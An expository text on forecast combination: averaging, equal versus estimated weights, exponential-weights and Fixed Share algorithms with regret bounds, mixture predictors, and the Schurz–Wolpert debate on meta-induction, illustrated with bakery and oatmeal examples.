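The last term can't be negative, so the average forecast never has a larger squared error than its members have on average. This holds for every outcome, without any assumption about the series. A baker who would otherwise pick a model at random should therefore average the forecasts. The average can still have a larger squared error than the best member, whose squared error was only 4 in the example.

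Averaging forecasts brings the loss below the members' mean loss by an amount equal to the spread of the forecasts. Averaging a random forest of 250 trees with one of 500 trees gains almost nothing, because the two make nearly the same forecasts. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the models share, such as failing to predict a break that happens tomorrow.

### The record of combined forecasts

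Economists have studied forecast combinations since Bates and Granger proposed them in 1969. Stock and Watson found that an economic indicator's success in one period was nearly unrelated to its success in the next, but that combining the indicators' forecasts beat the benchmark fairly reliably. In the GRATIS study, weighting nine forecasts by their predicted errors gave a lower median error than choosing one of them.

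Cross-validation can also produce the models to be averaged. Barrow and Crone (2016), in *Cross-validation aggregation for combining autoregressive neural network forecasts*, fitted a neural network to the training part of each split and averaged the forecasts, instead of using the splits to select one model. In tests on simulated series and 111 series from a forecasting competition, this improved accuracy significantly, especially for short series and long horizons.

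Combining forecasts does not always improve accuracy. Barrow and Crone describe a 2013 study by Sorić and Lolić that combined euro-area inflation forecasts in a similar way. The combination was significantly more accurate at longer horizons but brought no improvement at short ones.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters have often failed to beat equal weights with estimated ones. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because giving a good model and a mediocre one the same weight seems wasteful. Part of the explanation is that estimated weights contain random error.

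Suppose two models are right on average, their errors have variances of 1 and 1.21, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. If the first model has weight $w$, the combination's expected squared error is

$$0.968+0.45\,(w-0.733)^2.$$

The best weight for the first model is therefore 73%. Compared with that weight, equal weights add 0.025 to the expected squared error, and using the first model alone adds 0.032. A baker who knew which model was better would therefore still do slightly worse by picking it than by averaging the two.

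Estimating $w$ from $n$ independent past forecasts adds about $0.968/n$ to the error on average, so equal weights are better with fewer than about 40 past forecasts. With ten models there are nine weights to estimate, which adds roughly nine times as much. If equal weights still add 0.025, it takes about 350 past forecasts for estimated weights to do better. Drift makes estimation harder still, because the weights that were best in the past may not be best in the forecast window.

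Estimated weights can succeed when there is enough data. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) reports that stacking, which learns how to combine models from their performance on held-out data, outperformed 203 individual algorithms at predicting missing links in networks.

### The exponential-weights algorithm

The weights can also change every day as results come in. Computer scientists study this as prediction with expert advice, where the "experts" are the candidate models. They assume nothing about the series, which could even be chosen by an opponent who wants the forecaster to fail. The aim is to keep regret small. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the candidate that turns out, in hindsight, to be best.

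The standard method is exponential weights:

1. Give each of the $m$ candidates a weight of 1.
2. Each day, forecast the weighted average of the candidates' forecasts.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply each candidate's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss that day and $\eta$ is a positive number called the learning rate.

Suppose the candidate models for forecasting whether the daily oatmeal will be tasty are "repeat", "switch" and "always tasty". The loss is still the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, and $\eta=\log 2$, so each mistake halves a candidate's weight. The oatmeal was tasty yesterday.

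| Day | Weight of "repeat" | Weight of "switch" | Weight of "always tasty" | Forecast probability of tasty | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% | tasty | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 80% | not tasty | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 67% | not tasty | 0.67 |

"Repeat" was wrong once and the other two were wrong twice, so after day three the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The combination's total loss is 1.8 and Repeat's is 1, so the combination's regret is 0.8. It did worse than forecasting 50% every day, which would have lost 1.5.

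### A bound that holds for every series

Let $\widehat L$ be the combination's total loss over $T$ days and $L^*$ that of the best candidate, with every daily loss between 0 and 1. The proof follows the total weight of all candidates:

1. The total starts at $m$. At the end, the best candidate alone has a weight of $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so the total is at least that.
2. Suppose the candidates' weighted average loss on some day is $a$. By Hoeffding's lemma, which also appeared in the proof for cross-validation, that day multiplies the total weight by at most $e^{-\eta a+\eta^2/8}$.
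3. The combination's own loss that day is at most $a$, for absolute error, squared error and any other convex loss.
4. The final total is therefore at most $m\,e^{-\eta\widehat L+\eta^2T/8}$. Comparing this with step 1 and taking logarithms gives
$$\widehat L-L^*\le\frac{\log m}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$
5. The right-hand side is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\log m/T}$, the setting that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) attributes to Freund and Schapire. The bound is then
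$$\widehat L-L^*\le\sqrt{\frac{T\log m}{2}}.$$

With 50 candidates and 1,000 days, the regret is at most 44, or 0.044 a day. With 5,000 candidates it is at most 65. The bound per day shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, and unlike the bound for cross-validation, it doesn't require independent draws or even a stationary process.

The losses must be bounded. Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) explains that an opponent could otherwise keep shrinking the scale of the losses, so that the forecaster never recovers from the first loss. If daily losses can range from 0 to 10 loaves, the bound is ten times as large as it is for losses from 0 to 1.

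### Why picking the leader is not enough

A forecaster who picks the candidate with the best record each day has no such guarantee. Suppose the days run tasty, bad, bad, tasty, tasty, bad, bad and so on. Scoring starts on the second day, and the forecaster breaks ties in favour of "repeat". The answer changes on the first scored day, so "repeat" is wrong and "switch" takes the lead. The next day the answer stays the same, so "switch" is wrong and the two are level again. This pattern repeats, so the forecaster is wrong every day, while each candidate is wrong only half the time.

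Over 100 days, following the leader has a regret of 50. On the same series, exponential weights with the best $\eta$ for 100 days loses about 53 and has a regret of about 3, because its weights stay close to 50% for each candidate.

*Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) shows that an opponent can do this to any rule that picks one of two candidates predictably. Picking at random, with probabilities equal to the exponential weights, restores the bound for the expected loss if the opponent must set the losses before seeing the draw.

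### Why this does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems

With equal weight on all 100-day histories, every forecaster has an average total loss of 50, including exponential weights, "repeat" and "switch". But whichever of "repeat" and "switch" does better in hindsight on each history has an average loss of 46, because chance puts one of them ahead in most histories. Every forecaster therefore has an average regret of 4 against this pair.

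The regret bound for two candidates and 100 days is 5.9, so the two results are compatible. Together they show that exponential weights is close to the best possible, because every forecaster has an average regret of 4 and so must have a regret of at least 4 on some history.

The bound limits only the combination's loss relative to the candidates. If "repeat" and "switch" are both wrong half the time, the combination may be wrong about half the time too. The theorem guarantees a good forecast only if at least one candidate is good.

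### Low total regret and one bad window

Suppose "repeat" is right for 100 days and "switch" is right for the next 100. Each has a total loss of 100. Exponential weights, with $\eta$ set for 200 days, has a total loss of about 100.5, so its regret is only 0.5. But it loses about 4 in the first half and 96 in the second, when "switch" loses nothing. This happens because "repeat" leads by 100 after day 100, so its weight stays above one half for the next 99 days.

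*Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments* (Hazan and Seshadhri, 2009) gives a similar example for squared loss. The outcome is 1 for the first half of the record and −1 for the second, and the forecaster predicts the mean of the past. The best constant forecast in hindsight is 0, and the forecaster's regret against it grows only logarithmically in $T$. But in the second half alone, its squared error averages about 2 a day, while a constant forecast of −1 would have no error.

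Low regret over the whole record therefore doesn't protect a baker who cares about one particular week.

### Bounding the regret on every interval

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compared the forecaster with the best sequence of candidates, which can use a different one in each segment of the record. For losses such as bounded squared error, if the sequence switches $k$ times in $T$ days, their method loses more than it by an amount of the order of

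$$k\log m+k\log\frac Tk.$$

Their algorithm, Fixed Share, adds a step to exponential weights. After each update, it takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among the candidates. If $v_j$ is candidate $j$'s share of the weight after the update, its new share is

$$\frac{\alpha}{m}+(1-\alpha)\,v_j.$$

No share can fall below $\alpha/m$, so a candidate that starts doing well can recover quickly. In the 200-day example, with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\eta=0.71$, the loss in the second half falls from 96 to about 7.

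Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove that with suitable settings, the regret of Fixed Share on every interval of at most $\tau$ days is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{2}\log(e\,m\,\tau)}.$$

The forecast window is such an interval, so the bound covers it even if the process changes on the window's first day. The table shows the bound for 50 candidates with settings suited to the window's length.

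| Days in the window | Limit on regret | Limit per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.9 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 11.2 | 0.37 |
| 365 | 44.4 | 0.12 |
| 3,650 | 154.7 | 0.04 |

If the best candidate's daily loss is 0.05 lower than its rivals', the window has to last about seven years before the daily regret limit falls to that difference. Over a week, a regret limit of 4.9 is hardly a restriction, since the loss can't exceed 7.

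Hazan and Seshadhri defined adaptive regret as the largest regret on any interval, and designed a method to limit it. Each day, the method starts a new copy of a learning algorithm that ignores all earlier data. It weights the copies by their recent success, so after a change, a copy trained only on data from the new process can take over. To save time, it keeps only about $\log T$ copies. For losses such as bounded squared error, the adaptive regret is on the order of $\log^2 T$.

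Hazan and Seshadhri tested the method on investments in randomly chosen S&P 500 stocks over 1,000 trading days. It raised the annual return by one to two percentage points compared with the same algorithm without restarts.

For other losses, the best possible adaptive regret in many problems grows like $\sqrt T$, which is no restriction on intervals of about $\sqrt T$ days or less. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) therefore aims for a bound that depends mainly on the interval's length. Its method runs copies on intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on, so only about $\log_2 t$ copies are active on day $t$. Any stretch of time can be split into a few of these intervals. For example, days 1–30 split into 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–23, 24–27, 28–29 and 30.

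If the original algorithm's regret after $\tau$ days is at most $C\sqrt\tau$, the new method's regret on any interval of $\tau$ days ending on day $s$ is at most

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt2-1}\,C\sqrt\tau+40\log(s+1)\sqrt\tau.$$

The bound grows at nearly the best possible rate, but its constants are very large. For a week that ends on day 1,000, the second term alone is over 700. Orabona gives a version with smaller constants, but combining the copies still adds about 16 to the bound for that week, more than twice the largest possible loss.

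For squared error, *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) uses a version of Fixed Share to derive a bound that hardly depends on the length of the interval. With 50 candidates and an interval ending on day 1,000, the bound is about 30 if the loss is half the squared error and errors are at most 1. That is useful over several hundred days but not over a week, when the total loss can't exceed 3.5 anyway.

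Better algorithms can't remove the problem. If the candidates are "repeat" and "switch" and all seven-day sequences are equally likely, any forecaster's average regret over the seven days is 1.09 errors, so at least one sequence causes that much regret or more. If each day instead matches the previous one with probability 0.55, "repeat" is expected to make only 0.7 fewer errors a week than "switch", which is less than the regret that no method can rule out.

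### Mixtures of probability forecasts

Mixture predictors combine models that give a probability to every possible series. If model $k$ gives the series so far a probability of $\mu_k$, the mixture gives it

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mu_k,$$

where the $w_k$ are positive and add up to 1. As with Solomonoff induction, the weights limit the extra loss. Measured in bits, the mixture's total loss is at most $\log_2(1/w_k)$ more than model $k$'s, which is 5.6 bits with 50 equally weighted models.

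Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, considers sets of models of any size, including infinite ones, and assumes that the data-generating process belongs to the set. He proves that for any forecaster, some mixture of models in the set does nearly as well. The mixture's expected loss after $n$ days is at most about $8\log n$ higher than the forecaster's, whichever process in the set generates the data. The theorem doesn't show how to find the mixture.

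If the process is not in the set, mixtures can fail. Ryabko shows that for some sets, there is a forecaster whose average daily loss approaches that of the best member, but every mixture of the members keeps losing a fixed amount more per day. This can't happen with a finite list, because the limit of $\log_2(1/w_k)$ bits always holds there. Ryabko concludes that it is better to use a set large enough to contain the true process, even if nobody can then predict all its members well.

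Between these two cases, Ryabko considers a process that is outside the set but that some member still predicts with an error that goes to zero. Some mixture of members then also has an error that goes to zero, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

### Schurz's case for meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz, one of the critics of the uniform average, uses regret bounds to answer David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that past success cannot justify induction, because relying on past success is itself induction. Schurz proposes meta-induction, which applies induction to prediction methods, weighting each by its past success. In the long run, meta-induction does at least as well as the best method available to it, in every possible world. In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2016), Schurz argues that this guarantee only seems to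 conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem.

Wolpert objects that regret bounds don't change expected performance, because every method still has the same average performance over all series. He thinks the bounds reflect correlations between the errors of different methods, which the no-free-lunch theorems don't restrict.

Over 100 days, the loss from combining "repeat" and "switch" with exponential weights never exceeds the loss from "repeat" by more than 5.9. If "repeat" is wrong every day, it loses 100 while the combination loses only about 3, so the combination wins by about 97. Since their average losses over all histories are equal, many small defeats must offset the combination's few large wins. The comparison between the two search algorithms with three candidates is lopsided in the same way.

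Wolpert calls this a free lunch but doubts that it tells anyone how to predict. In standard Bayesian decision theory, people choose the method with the lowest expected loss under their own prior, so the pattern of large wins and small defeats doesn't affect their choice. He adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and rarely switch between them, so the bounds have little to do with scientific practice.

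### Schurz's reply

Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that the equal averages depend on a prior biased against induction. For infinite series, the uniform prior gives zero probability to all worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run. There are uncountably many such worlds, and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction can succeed. Schurz argues that averaging over priors doesn't help, because it only brings back the uniform prior at a higher level.

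Schurz is right about the average over priors, as the proof of Wolpert's second theorem for optimisation shows. But this gives no reason to expect low loss. The regret bound holds without a prior, but any claim about how well meta-induction will predict needs a prior, or at least a candidate that is known to be good. Wolpert's point about expected loss is therefore compatible with Schurz's point about regret, and both are correct.

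Wolpert and Schurz also disagree about what "optimal" means. Wolpert shows that under some priors, anti-cross-validation does better than random guessing and cross-validation does worse than random guessing. He concludes that no such method is sure to succeed whenever any method does. The box with two good packets of oats and two bad ones is an example. Schurz answers that the optimality theorem covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can use. If the household adds anti-cross-validation to its candidates and combines it with cross-validation by exponential weights, its loss on the last packets of 20 such boxes is at most 2.6, compared with 20 for cross-validation alone.

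This answers the example but doesn't make meta-induction optimal among all methods. The enlarged combination also has an opposite, which forecasts 30% whenever the combination forecasts 70%. The household can't add this opposite to the list, because it would need to know the combination's forecast in order to calculate that same forecast. By Putnam's argument, if the combination is computable, there is also a series on which it does badly and another computable forecaster is always right.

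Schurz concedes that meta-induction can have a small regret in the short run, but he considers this acceptable because the method does well in regular environments and avoids large losses in others. Whether the regret is small depends on the length of the forecast window. For two candidates and a fresh start, the bound on regret is 1.6 errors in a week (about 22% of the days) and 15.9 in two years (about 2%).
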